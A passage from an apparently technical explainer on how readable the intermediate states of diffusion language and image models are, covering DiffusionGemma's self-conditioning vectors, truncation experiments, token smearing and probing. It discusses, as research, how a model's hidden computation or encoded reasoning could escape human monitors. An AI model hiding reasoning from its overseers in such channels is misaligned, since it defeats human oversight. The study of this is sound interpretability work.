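*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reaches a more favourable result for diffusion by letting the number of steps grow with the problem. If the number of steps grows as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, masked models can solve exactly the problems in the class NC, which are those that many processors can solve quickly in parallel. Masked models can also imitate a left-to-right model's chain of thought, though somewhat inefficiently. In theory, then, denoising steps can do serial work. In a basic masked model, however, the intermediate results are tokens on the canvas, so a person could at least inspect the states this work passes through.

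A more direct test would be to give DiffusionGemma problems that need many dependent steps, without letting it write out any reasoning. If it did much better than Gemma 4, it would probably be using its extra depth. Engels and colleagues list this as an open question.

A model with low opaque depth can still use a method that is hard to follow. One denoising step produces 256 predictions and one pass of Gemma 4 produces a single token, but their depths differ by only about 10% because operations that run in parallel count once. The change from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7" would be just as unexplained in a model with a ratio of 1.1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that text diffusion models may lose the explanatory value of a chain of thought even if their opaque depth is similar.

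### Who decides what is readable

The largest uncertainty comes from choosing which points count as readable. For DiffusionGemma, this choice changes the result by a factor of 26, far more than the calculator's usual error. The choice is also all or nothing, so the measure would have no intermediate value if people could understand most but not all of what the vectors carry.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the choice involves judgement, even with their question test and training criterion. Engels and colleagues report the depth under both assumptions, then use experiments on the vectors to argue for the lower figure.

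Sheffield and colleagues, mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a stricter rule that anyone can apply before a model is trained. A state counts as readable if it consists of tokens, or other human media such as images, that the model first learned to produce by imitating human data. Developers must not have added new kinds of output since then, or trained the model to treat the old ones as a different kind of data. Training also must not send error signals back through the state, because this could turn it into a code that people can't read.

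Under this rule, LLaDA has low opaque depth because it passes only tokens and masks between steps. Many image diffusion models also have low opaque depth because they pass on a partly finished image. DiffusionGemma has high opaque depth because it passes on weighted mixtures of token embeddings, which its parent model never received as input during original training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, however, rated such mixtures in a chain of thought as readable.

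Sheffield and colleagues consider the experiments by Engels and colleagues worthwhile but doubt that such methods can fully replace a written chain of thought. They predict that the methods will work less well as models get larger, but they report no experiments on DiffusionGemma to support this.

Their rule fails to catch some unreadable reasoning. A chain of thought that reinforcement learning has turned into gibberish still counts as readable if it began as ordinary language. LLaDA also passes, although Sheffield and colleagues suspect that text diffusion models will be harder to follow than left-to-right ones. They also considered limiting how many tokens a model may produce in one pass. They thought a sentence at a time would be fine and 10,000 tokens would be concerning. DiffusionGemma's 256 tokens fall between the two.

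The stricter rule is useful to a developer deciding whether to build a model, because there are no states to test yet. It is less informative about an existing model. For example, it would classify DiffusionGemma's vectors as unreadable whether they carried plain guesses at the next words or a code nobody could decipher.

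## Whether words capture what one step passes to the next

The self-conditioning vectors are the part of DiffusionGemma's bottleneck that a person can't read directly. Engels and colleagues tested whether a few ordinary words could replace them. They reduced each vector to a handful of tokens and checked whether the model's answers got worse, then looked at which tokens remained. If words are enough, the lower of their two depth figures applies, which is 1.1 times Gemma 4's depth rather than up to 28.6 times.

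### The logit lens

The standard way to read a network's internal vectors as words is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The last operation in a language model converts the final vector at each position into a score for every vocabulary token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector from an earlier layer, which gives a ranked list of the tokens the model would produce if it stopped there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way to trace a prediction through a network's layers.

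*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applied the lens to models that reason in continuous vectors instead of written words. The task was to apply a polynomial rule repeatedly, so the researchers knew the correct value after each round. They measured how much probability the lens assigned to that value at a chosen layer and position. The model is probably working through the rounds if the correct values emerge gradually, but it may be using a shortcut if the final answer appears unusually early.

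The lens can produce nonsense even when a layer contains the information, because an early layer may represent a word differently from the final layer. Engels and colleagues struggled to get it working on the layers inside a denoising step. In a trial with one short prompt on LLaDA, the masked model, the lens gave mostly unrelated words until about layer 25.

The self-conditioning vectors are an easier case. Each is a probability-weighted average of token embeddings, so anyone running the model can look up exactly which words went into it and in what proportions. But each vector has 262,144 weights, far too many for a person to read, so the experiment had to test how many of them the model needs.

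### Cutting each vector down to a few words

Engels and colleagues tried two rules. One keeps the *k* most probable tokens at each position, and the other keeps every token whose probability is at least *p*. Both rules then divide the remaining probability evenly among all the other tokens. With a vocabulary of six tokens, the rules work like this:

| Token | Original probability | Keep those above *p* = 0.03 | Keep the top *k* = 1 |
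|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.0167 | 0.08 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.0167 | 0.08 |
| F | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.08 |

With *p* = 0.03, three tokens keep their probabilities. The other three had 0.05 between them, so each gets 0.0167.

In practice, the change happens in the logits. Every discarded token gets the same logit,

c = ln(R / (V − n))

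where *R* is the sum of *e* to the power of each discarded logit, *V* is the vocabulary size and *n* is the number of tokens kept. This leaves the total unchanged, so the kept tokens have exactly the same probabilities as before. The model then builds its vectors from the new probabilities in the usual way.

In DiffusionGemma's real vocabulary, a leftover probability of 0.05 would be spread over about 262,000 tokens, giving each roughly 0.0000002. Together, these tokens add about 5% of the average of all embeddings to the vector. That average is practically the same whichever words the rule discarded, so the new vector contains almost no information about them.

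The top-8 rule always keeps eight tokens, while the 0.03 rule keeps only one when that token has nearly all the probability. The 0.03 rule can't keep more than 33, because 34 such probabilities would add up to more than 1. If no token reaches 0.03, it keeps none, and the vector becomes the plain average of the whole vocabulary.

A lower *p* is a looser limit, which can confuse readers who know "top-*p*" as a common sampling method. In their summary of the study, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues concede that "threshold" or "cutoff" would have been a better label.

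Engels and colleagues applied each rule at every position and every denoising step, and reran the model with its reasoning mode on. They used Natural2Code and LiveCodeBench to test programming, GPQA to test graduate-level science, and variants of the AMC, AIME and IMO competitions to test mathematics. Scores tended to rise as the rules kept more tokens. Keeping the top 8 tokens, or every token above 0.03, was enough to match the unmodified model.

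The vectors still matter, because at rejected positions they are the only record of what the model had predicted. *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (2025), which proposed a similar channel for other text models, calls the underlying problem the "sampling wall". Choosing one token discards the rest of the probability distribution, so the next step can't use it. In DiffusionGemma, a vector reduced to a few words still carries the main predictions to the next step.

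The reduced vectors also contain slightly more information than the words alone, because the kept tokens retain their exact probabilities. A difference between 0.60 and 0.61 could in principle carry information that no reader would notice, and this experiment wouldn't detect it.

Engels and colleagues also point out that their rules might exaggerate the damage. The model never saw vectors with leftover probability spread so evenly in training, so it may handle them badly just because they are unfamiliar. One alternative is to give the discarded tokens no probability. In the six-token example, this would raise the kept probabilities from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05 to 0.63, 0.32 and 0.05, making the model look more certain than it was. Another is to divide the leftover probability according to how common each word is in ordinary text.

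### What the surviving words are

A vector made of eight tokens is only readable if the tokens make sense. Engels and colleagues suspected that most were simply guesses at the final text. To check, they ran DiffusionGemma on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. They let it write up to 1,024 tokens, or four canvases, and made it use all 48 denoising steps. At every step and position, they put each kept token into the first category that fitted:

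| Category | The kept token… |
|---|---|
| Final token | matches the final token at the same position |
| Adjacent token | matches a final token up to 10 positions away |
| Similar to final | is one of the 50 tokens closest in meaning to the final token |
| Similar to adjacent | is close in meaning to a final token nearby |
| Other | fits none of these descriptions |

They measured closeness in meaning by comparing embeddings from Gemma 4 31B, a larger left-to-right model. The second category covers cases where the model had the right word but not its exact position.

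With the 0.03 rule, more than 85% of the kept tokens fell into one of the first four categories, even in the first denoising steps. With the top-8 rule, many tokens fell into "Other", especially late in the run. By then the model usually gives one token at each position nearly all the probability, but the rule still keeps seven more. If the leading token has a probability of 0.999, those seven share at most 0.001. They are probably noise, though Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out that such tokens carry hidden reasoning. The 0.03 rule drops them, and the benchmark scores show that the model works without them.

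The early steps are the most informative part of this result. DiffusionGemma normally finishes in about 12 steps, so in most of the 48 steps the text had probably already stopped changing, and the kept token was bound to match the final one. The 85% figure is also a share of kept tokens rather than positions, and it excludes any position so uncertain that no token reached 0.03.

The categories are also fairly broad. A window of 10 positions on either side contains 21 final tokens, and with 50 similar tokens for each, around 1,070 different tokens could count as explained. That is only 0.4% of the vocabulary, so a random token would rarely qualify, but commas and words like "the" appear in almost any stretch of 21 tokens. Comparing the early guesses with the final text of an unrelated prompt would show how many matches come from common words alone.

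The "similar" category can also hide important differences. The digits 7 and 8 probably have similar embeddings, so if a model changed its answer from 8 to 7, the 8 could be counted as similar to the final token. A reader could still understand the 8, but the category would not show that the model had changed its answer.

The test can also make the opposite error and count readable tokens as uninterpretable. Engels and colleagues note in their summary that the unexplained early tokens, which they put at about 10%, may still be readable. Some could be guesses at a different phrasing of the sentence, and others could be intermediate results that the model used and then removed. Anyone checking the model's reasoning would particularly want to see those intermediate results.

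### Repetition loops under tighter limits

Scores fell when the rules kept fewer than eight tokens. A replication in August 2026 found that most of this drop came from repetition, rather than from a need for several candidates at each position. With tightly truncated vectors, the model often got stuck repeating the same token and never reached an answer.

The researchers then made the sampler more cautious:

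| Setting | Default | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum denoising steps | 48 | 96 |
| Temperature, first step to last | 0.8 to 0.4 | 1.0 to 0.5 |
| Entropy bound for accepting tokens, in nats | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The lower entropy bound makes the sampler accept fewer tokens at once, two instead of four in the earlier example with five positions. The higher temperature keeps the model's predictions from becoming sharp too quickly, and the extra steps give the model more chances to revise. With these settings, the loops largely disappeared, and the model kept most of its performance even when each vector contained only the most probable token.

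Truncation seems to have worsened the model's existing tendency to loop. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the model often looped after the first training stage when limited to 48 steps, even without truncation. On GPQA questions it would start with sensible reasoning, then suddenly repeat itself. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the entropy dropped and triggered early stopping. The second training stage fixed most of this, but the released model still occasionally produces strings like "the the the", which the DiffusionGemma team attributes to the small number of steps.

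The two sets of results are compatible. In the original study, eight words per position were enough at the default settings. The replication indicates that most of the loss below eight came from runs breaking down rather than from the model lacking words it needed. When removing information from a network hurts its performance, the cause may be that the network needed the information or that the altered input was unfamiliar. When performance holds up, the result is easier to interpret, because it shows that the network can do those tasks without the removed information.

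A much smaller text model shows how much familiarity can matter. Deschenaux, Ilieva and colleagues (2026), in *Loopholing All the Way*, built LAW, a model that passes only mixtures of word embeddings from step to step. At a temperature of 0.1, these mixtures come close to single words. They trained one version without exposing it to sharpened mixtures, and another with mixtures that they randomly sharpened or flattened. The table gives the percentage of grade-school mathematics problems that each version solved:

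| Training | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixtures | 35.8 | 24.8 |
| Randomly sharpened or flattened mixtures | 42.2 | 48.8 |

The low temperature hurt only the version that wasn't trained on sharpened mixtures. DiffusionGemma might likewise handle single-word vectors better after a little training on them, even at its default settings.

There is still some doubt about what the replication proves, because it changed three sampler settings together and allowed twice as many steps, which may have let the model recompute what the truncated vectors had lost. The DiffusionGemma team says that with up to 192 steps, the version from the first training stage was already close to writing one token at a time, in any order. The lower-ranked words may therefore be unnecessary when the model takes many steps but still help it finish in fewer. Even so, a reader would have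 to examine at most eight words per position.

### What the truncation test can miss

Benchmark scores are averages over many problems, so a few complete failures can go unnoticed. Engels and colleagues list the search for problems where truncation fails as an open question. The replication found a few tasks in which lower-ranked words affected the output.

The choice of benchmarks also made the test easier to pass. With its reasoning mode on, DiffusionGemma writes an average of 6,445 tokens per AIME 2026 problem, or about 25 canvases. The model can therefore carry a long argument from one canvas to the next in plain words and may need its vectors for little more than wording. Problems it had to solve within a single canvas, without writing out any working, would make it rely more on its vectors. If truncation made no difference there either, that would be much stronger evidence that the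 vectors are readable.

Truncation also can't show that the words have their usual meanings. A model that added 10 to every number, like the program Levy and colleagues described, would still pass the truncation test because the coded numbers are also words. The category results make such a code less likely, since most kept tokens match or resemble words in the final text. But a code could still use the unexplained tokens, the exact probabilities, or which wrong guess the model makes first.

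### Text models that work in a continuous space

The result also depends on DiffusionGemma building its vectors from word embeddings. Some other text diffusion models don't, and they may have no list of words to shorten. For example, continuous diffusion models, which add Gaussian noise to token vectors, usually convert the vectors into text only at the end.

This approach nearly disappeared after 2023, when researchers turned to masks and random tokens, but it returned in 2026. In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman (2026) thinks it returned mainly because of speed, since continuous models are easier to train to finish in very few steps. A model that needs only one or two steps can do little hidden work between them, but it leaves few intermediate states to examine.

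How readable these models are depends partly on what their vectors represent. LangFlow, one of the 2026 models, has one embedding per token and predicts a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so a reader could list its leading guesses at each step, much as with DiffusionGemma. However, the state is a noisy vector that typically moves only part of the way towards the prediction at each step, so it keeps a remainder from earlier steps. Truncating the prediction would not remove that remainder. Rounding the whole vector to the nearest word would, but it would also remove noise that the network expects, so a drop in performance would be hard to interpret.

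Two other models from 2026, ELF and LDLM, use contextual embeddings, in which a token's vector also depends on its neighbours. For example, "bank" has different vectors in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. Dieleman explains that a network can predict a probability for every token in a vocabulary of reasonable size, but not for every possible combination of a token and its context. Models of this type therefore predict the vector directly, so there are no word weights to read or truncate. Reading the vector as words would require a separate decoder, and one that works on finished vectors might not work on half-finished ones. Other researchers use one vector for a phrase, a sentence or even a paragraph, so the state corresponds even less closely to individual words.

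Continuous states can be readable, though. LAW starts from random tokens and then passes only mixtures of word embeddings until the last step. It therefore has no intermediate text, but every state after the first is a weighted list of words. The weights seem to matter more than in DiffusionGemma, since Deschenaux and colleagues report that passing single tokens instead of mixtures gave lower accuracy. A reader of LAW's states might therefore need several candidate words at each position, while one would usually be enough for DiffusionGemma.

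The models in *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* are harder to interpret because they pass tokens together with the network's final internal vector, without converting it into a mixture of word embeddings. In a mixture, a word with a probability of one in a billion has almost no effect, but an internal vector isn't weighted by probability, so it can contain strong patterns that barely change the most likely words. The logit lens could therefore produce a sensible list of guesses that leaves out most of the information in the vector.

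Developers may not have to give up performance to get readable vectors. When Deschenaux and colleagues made LAW pass internal vectors instead of word mixtures, its score on the mathematics problems fell from 35.8% to below 1.5%. Switching a loopholing model from internal vectors to word mixtures raised its score from 34.5% to 38.7%, but the same switch made the loopholing model's output worse on ordinary web text, by the researchers' measure. These were all small research models, so the results are weak evidence about what would work best in a large one.

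Research on left-to-right models that reason in vectors also suggests that word-based methods can work on states that aren't mixtures of words. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) found that simple methods could recover the expected reasoning steps from the vectors when the model answered correctly, but worked less well when it answered incorrectly.

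## Several candidate answers held at once

A self-conditioning vector can hold several words for one position, so DiffusionGemma can carry alternatives from step to step that never appear in any single text. These alternatives may reflect uncertainty about where a word goes or which of two sentences to write. The model could also develop several candidates in parallel. Parallel development would matter most for monitoring, because part of the computation would concern answers the model never gives.

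### Words without a fixed place

Sometimes a word is almost certain to appear but its exact position isn't settled, so DiffusionGemma spreads the word's probability over neighbouring positions. Engels and colleagues call this token smearing. They asked the model for a function that classifies sequences of balanced brackets. In the docstring (the comment describing what the function does), "bracket" was a candidate across a large part of the text before it settled into its final positions. Line breaks were candidates across an even larger part.

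No smearing appeared when the model filled in a Collatz sequence, where the next number is half the current one if that is even, or three times it plus one if it is odd. Starting from 7, this gives 22, 11, 34, 17 and so on. The model couldn't guess more than one number ahead, so it had no later numbers to spread around. The contrast suggests that smearing happens when the model can predict a word before it has worked out the surrounding text, though the evidence comes from only a few prompts.

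Little of this is visible in the canvas text. Suppose "bracket" has a probability of 0.2 at each of five neighbouring positions, so that the expected number of "bracket" tokens is one. If the sampler kept an independent draw at every position, it would write no "bracket" 33% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. The entropy rule prevents this. Each position has an entropy of at least 0.5 nats, so the sampler can accept at most one of the five in a single step. It fills the rest with random tokens, which leaves the word's spread across positions visible only in the vectors.

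### Two sentences on one canvas

Whole sequences can compete in the same way. Engels and colleagues asked how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning. At step 3, the predictions were a roughly equal mixture of a text with a one-digit answer and a text with a two-digit answer, most likely 12. A second digit pushes everything after it along by one position, so the later positions also had two candidates each. The one-digit version then won, by step 4 according to the main text and by step 6 according to a figure caption. (The digit was wrong at first, and the model corrected it later.)

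An invented sentence shows what this sequence smearing looks like to a reader:

| Position | If the answer is 9 | If the answer is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | square | 2 |
| 3 | numbers | square |
| 4 | lie | numbers |

With both versions equally likely, the probability at each position is split evenly between two tokens. Only two of the 16 ways to choose one token per position produce sensible text. The others include "1 square square lie".

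Engels and colleagues find this somewhat concerning and compare it to beam search, which keeps several partial texts and extends the most promising ones. Unlike beam search, which stores each text separately, DiffusionGemma passes on only the probabilities at each position. They note that the model used sequence smearing only for spacing in this example. They suspected that it might also hold two sentences with quite different meanings at once, but found no convincing evidence.

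### Arithmetic on a letter the model didn't choose

The August 2026 replication of the truncation experiments also tested whether the model computes with lower-ranked candidates. DiffusionGemma had to pick a letter between A and W, write it, and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It consistently picked G and answered J.

The researchers stopped a run partway through and added probability to another letter at the first position, keeping it below G. They let the run continue and measured how the probabilities at the answer position changed, averaged over several random seeds. The letter three places after the added one usually gained the most, while J lost probability. In one run, adding H switched the answer from J to K one step later, even though G was still the top choice at the first position. Someone reading only the top choices would have seen G followed by K and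 missed the H that explains the switch, which the full list of candidates would have shown.

They also added several letters at once. A trial counted as a success only if the counterpart of every added letter gained more than the average for other possible answers. Trials succeeded more often than chance would predict. For example, if each counterpart were equally likely to land above or below that average, a trial with three added letters would succeed one time in eight. The model can therefore process several candidates in parallel, at least on this task.

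The researchers' explanation is that a shift through the alphabet is easy to carry out as a linear operation, which acts on each part of a mixture separately. Imagine the 26 letters spaced evenly around a circle. Moving three places forward is then a rotation *R* of about 41.5 degrees, and

R(0.6 G + 0.3 H) = 0.6 J + 0.3 K

so one operation shifts both candidates and keeps their weights. Multiplying a letter's place in the alphabet by three would triple its angle, and no single rotation does that for every letter. Taking an absolute value folds the number line in half, which a linear operation on that line can't do either. The researchers found no significant effect for multiplication or absolute value.

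This explanation fits the results but is incomplete. If the network gave each letter its own independent direction, a linear operation could work like a lookup table and send each letter to any target, so multiplication would be no harder than a shift. The explanation therefore requires a more compact code, such as the circle. But a single circle isn't enough, because the midpoint between G and I lies almost exactly on the line from the centre to H, which would make "G or I" hard to distinguish from a slightly weaker H. The network would need additional dimensions to keep the candidates apart, and finding out how it represents them would require looking inside it.

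### A palindrome overtaken by its rival

In the letter task, the researchers supplied the rival candidates themselves. To test whether the model uses lower-ranked candidates on its own, they looked for a task in which one candidate gradually overtakes another. They found one by asking for a word-level palindrome, a sentence that reads the same when the order of its words is reversed.

For the first few steps, the canvas read "All leaves fall when leaves fall all". Meanwhile, the probability of "All for one and one for all" rose from almost nothing until that sentence replaced the first one and stayed to the end. The researchers could prevent the replacement by removing the second sentence's probability partway through.

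The takeover also fixed a mistake. The idiom is a palindrome, but the sentence about leaves isn't, since in reverse it begins "all fall leaves". The lower-ranked candidate was therefore the better answer, and removing it could leave the model with a worse one. The two sentences also differ in meaning, so this may be the kind of sequence smearing that Engels and colleagues looked for.

The experiment supports the view that the rival's early probability helped it to win. Removing the rival for only one step would be a useful further test. If its probability quickly recovered, the network would probably be recomputing that answer from the prompt. If its probability stayed low, that would be stronger evidence that the model had been building on the probabilities passed from step to step.

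Such cases are probably uncommon. The researchers couldn't easily find parallel computation in other settings, and on average the model keeps most of its benchmark performance with one word per position under a cautious sampler. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) also found, in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, that ordinary language models make little use of mixtures. They studied Soft Thinking, which replaces each written reasoning token with a soft embedding like DiffusionGemma's, but without extra training.

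The researchers replaced one of these mixtures with the embedding of its most likely token in QwQ-32B, a left-to-right reasoning model. The network's internal vectors barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). This was partly because the mixtures were already close to single tokens, with a mean entropy of 0.18 nats. But when the researchers gave evenly weighted mixtures to Pythia-1B, another pretrained model, its predictions also narrowed sharply in the last layers. The predictions of a copy with random weights didn't, so the researchers attribute the narrowing to training on next-token prediction.

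DiffusionGemma started from a model with that kind of training, but its developers then trained it to take mixtures as input. This may be why it responds to a lower-ranked letter, while QwQ-32B hardly responds to mixtures. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also observe that many mixtures combine tokens such as "(" and "{", which reflects uncertainty about syntax rather than competing lines of reasoning. Most of the smearing in DiffusionGemma seems to reflect similarly minor uncertainty.

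### Which alternatives belong together

The replication concludes that the model's states remain readable even in these unusual cases, because every rival it found was an ordinary letter or word. However, a list of candidates for each position doesn't show which candidates belong together.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* illustrates denoising with a toy canvas that holds one adjective and one noun. Suppose the adjective is equally likely to be "red" or "blue", and the noun is equally likely to be "sunset" or "moon". At least three situations fit these probabilities:

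| Pair | Matching pairs | Swapped pairs | No connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| red sunset | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| blue moon | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| red moon | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| blue sunset | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In every column, each of the four words has a total probability of 0.5. Someone who sees only these totals can't tell whether the model is giving probability to "red sunset" or "red moon".

The ambiguity shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If "red" has probability *a* and "sunset" has probability *b*, the probability of "red sunset" must lie between

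max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

When both are 0.5, this range runs from 0 to 0.5 and is barely informative. At 0.7 it runs from 0.4 to 0.7, and at 0.95 from 0.90 to 0.95. So pairings are hardest to recover when two alternatives are about equally likely, as in step 3 of the square-number example. When one sequence is clearly more likely, its words tend to have similar probabilities, which gives the reader another clue to the pairing.

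The next denoising step receives the same probabilities the reader sees, along with the tokens on the canvas, so the vectors can't contain a separate record of which words go together. The network has to work this out again from the prompt, the canvas and what it learned about language in training. This makes it harder for the model to carry several long, unrelated arguments from one step to the next, as a real beam search could. A code hidden in the exact probabilities could get around this limit, but none of these experiments found one.

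Knowledge of language helps a reader too. Most people would guess "red sunset" and "blue moon", and could separate the two palindromes even though their five differing positions allow 32 combinations. This knowledge helps much less with reasoning. If the candidates for an answer are 8 and 9, and several positions in the working also hold two plausible numbers each, a reader may not be able to tell which working supports which answer.

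Both views are partly right. The lists show the model's candidates, but they can leave out the connections between them that a reader needs to follow the model's reasoning. A person could recover some of these connections by fixing one word and rerunning the step. If setting the adjective to "red" raises the probability of "sunset", the model links the two. The letter experiment worked in a similar way, but testing every pair of candidates on a 256-position canvas would take very many runs.

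### Models whose vectors aren't word mixtures

DiffusionGemma gives a reader an exact list of candidates to start from, but CODI, a method for training left-to-right models to reason in vectors instead of written steps, does not. A model trained with CODI passes its final internal vector through a small trained network and uses the result as its next input. The logit lens can still rank words, but the model doesn't build its next input from that ranking.

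The rankings can also be very long. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* tested CODI and a related method, Coconut, on two small base models each. In three of the four combinations, the top 10 tokens typically held at least 90% of the probability. In the fourth, CODI built on Llama-3.2-1B, reaching that share took about 5,000 tokens.

Despite this, the researchers recovered a good deal from the top 10 alone. For grade-school math problems that the CODI models answered correctly, they looked for a complete, valid chain of calculations. They found one in roughly 70% of cases when they could take numbers from the question, but in no more than 17% when every number had to come from the vectors, which suggests the vectors hold mainly intermediate results. Chains borrowed from other problems turned up at most 8% of the time, so the matches weren't simply chance.

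These matches don't prove that the models used the calculations. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* calls its evidence correlational and warns that the vectors may be readable because the models were trained on written solutions. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) calls such vectors "faithful, compressed encodings" of reasoning because a linear formula can recover from them the internal states of a model that writes out its steps. But recovering information from a vector doesn't show that the latent reasoning model relies on it.

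Experiments that intervene on CODI have had more mixed results. According to a review in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), some found vectors that alternate between storing results and computing new ones, while others found shortcuts that copy information directly to the answer. CODI could therefore produce a sensible list of intermediate results and also have a shortcut that bypasses them.

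## What an unfinished image reveals

An image diffusion model passes a partly finished picture from one denoising step to the next, and anyone can look at it. For the first few steps the picture looks like noise, but the network's activations already contain information about where objects will appear. Much of the work on reading image models has therefore tried to interpret the activations.

### From a noisy image to a predicted one

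Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, give the standard formula for adding noise to an image:

x_t = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

Here x₀ is the clean image, ε is the noise and *a* is the signal share, which is close to 1 for a slightly noisy image and close to 0 for almost pure noise. The network receives x_t and predicts ε. Rearranging the formula gives the predicted clean output, the model's current estimate of the finished image:

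predicted x₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a) · predicted ε) / √a

Suppose a pixel has a noisy value of 0.5, the signal share a is 0.25 and the predicted noise is 0.2. Then √(1 − a) is 0.866 and √a is 0.5, so the predicted clean value is (0.5 − 0.173) / 0.5, or about 0.65.

This value is an average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. Training minimises the squared error of the noise prediction, and the mean is the prediction with the lowest expected squared error. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) therefore treats a trained network's output as an approximation of the average noise, given the noisy image and the prompt. If the noise in the example is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the best prediction is 0.2. The true clean value is then either 1.0 or 0.31, and the predicted 0.65 is wrong in both cases.

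Early in a run, many different images are still possible, so their average is a blur. Errors in the predicted noise also matter more at this stage, because the formula multiplies them by √((1 − a)/a), which is 1.7 when the signal share a is 0.25 and about 10 when it is 0.01.

DiffusionGemma's predictions are mixtures too, but a reader can list the candidate words and their probabilities. When an image model predicts a pixel value of 0.65, the pixel could be almost certain to end up at 0.65, or equally likely to end up at 0.31 or 1.0, and the picture looks the same either way.

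Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open image models, applies the formula to a compressed version of the image. For a 512 × 512 pixel image, this is a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each point. A separate decoder turns the grid into pixels, so researchers can view the result at any step. The decoded image doesn't show the network's activations, which contain what the network computed to reach its prediction. The sampler normally discards the activations after each step, so they aren't part of the bottleneck.

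### Probing for depth

A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of activations can predict some property of the output. Researchers record activations from many runs, label them with the property's correct values and fit the weights. They keep the probe simple because a more powerful one might compute the property itself rather than detect it in the activations.

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, used probes to look for scene geometry in an early version of Stable Diffusion, which was trained without explicit depth information. They generated images in 15 steps, discarded unsuitable ones and kept 617. Other vision models labeled each finished image by outlining the main object and estimating the distance to each part of the scene. The probes were trained to predict these labels from the activations at a single layer and step.

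The outline scores below are Dice coefficients, calculated as twice the overlap between two regions divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match. Depth is scored by error, so lower is better.

| Activations from | Outline, step 5 | Outline, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Compression network | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
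| Denoising network with random weights | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

A probe can easily find chance patterns among hundreds of activations, so the random network serves as a control. In the trained network, nearly all the information was in place by step 5, when the picture still looked extremely noisy. The vision model that outlines objects failed on the early pictures, and for one image of a hotel room, the depth model failed until step 11. If a picture counts as readable only once such a tool works on it, that run made around ten passes through the network before it produced a readable state.

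There may have been more to see than this suggests. Chen and colleagues decoded the noisy image at each step, and decoding the predicted clean image would probably have shown more.

To check whether the network uses this information, they tried to move objects. They shifted each outline by 90 to 120 pixels in both directions, then adjusted the activations in the first five steps until the probe's output matched the new position, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. Over 1,855 runs, the object in the new image matched the shifted outline with a median Dice coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the unedited images. A similar change to the depth map, in the first three steps, reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. Edits in later steps did not move the objects effectively, even though the probes were at least as accurate by then.

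### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the properties that researchers choose to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of features without labels, and people work out afterwards what each feature responds to. The method assumes that a network represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, with only a few present at once. It rewrites an activation vector *x* as a short list of active features *z*, then rebuilds the vector from that list:

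z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc (x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder matrix W_enc gives each feature a score, and TopK keeps the *k* highest scores after ReLU. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the activations, and *b* is a learned offset. The set of directions is called a dictionary. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and x̂. Some versions limit the number of active features with a penalty instead of TopK. For example, *CASL* (2026) adds λ‖z‖₁, the total size of the feature scores multiplied by a constant, to the loss.

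For example, an activation vector might be (3, 3.2), and a dictionary might have three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). If the encoder uses the same directions and *b* is zero, the scores are 3, 3.2 and 4.34. With *k* = 1, only the third feature stays active, and it approximates both numbers with a small error. The rebuilt vector is 4.34 × (0.7, 0.7), or about (3.04, 3.04).

Researchers can also add a feature's direction to the activations, or subtract it, and see what happens to the image.

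### Layout early, style later

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) used this method to compare the beginning, middle and end of 50-step runs of Stable Diffusion 1.4, training separate autoencoders for each stage. Each autoencoder represented the 1,280 activations at one location with 10 or 20 active features out of 5,120.

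To label the features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts and used vision models to name and outline the objects in the finished images. A feature was labeled "dog" if its active area matched the outlines of dogs with an intersection over union (the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover) above 0.5.

They then tried to predict the layout of images from 5,000 new prompts. For each noun in a prompt, they marked the locations where the labels of the most active features were close to it in meaning. At the first step, when the predicted clean output showed nothing recognisable, the layout predictions had an average intersection over union of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished image. Accuracy rose until about halfway through the run and then levelled off.

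A score of 0.26 is a rough match, since two regions of equal size with that score share about 41% of their area. The layer that produced this score divides the image into only 8 × 8 cells, so even a perfect prediction would look blocky. Objects also tend to appear near the centre of pictures, so a comparison with a fixed central outline would show how much of the score is specific to each image.

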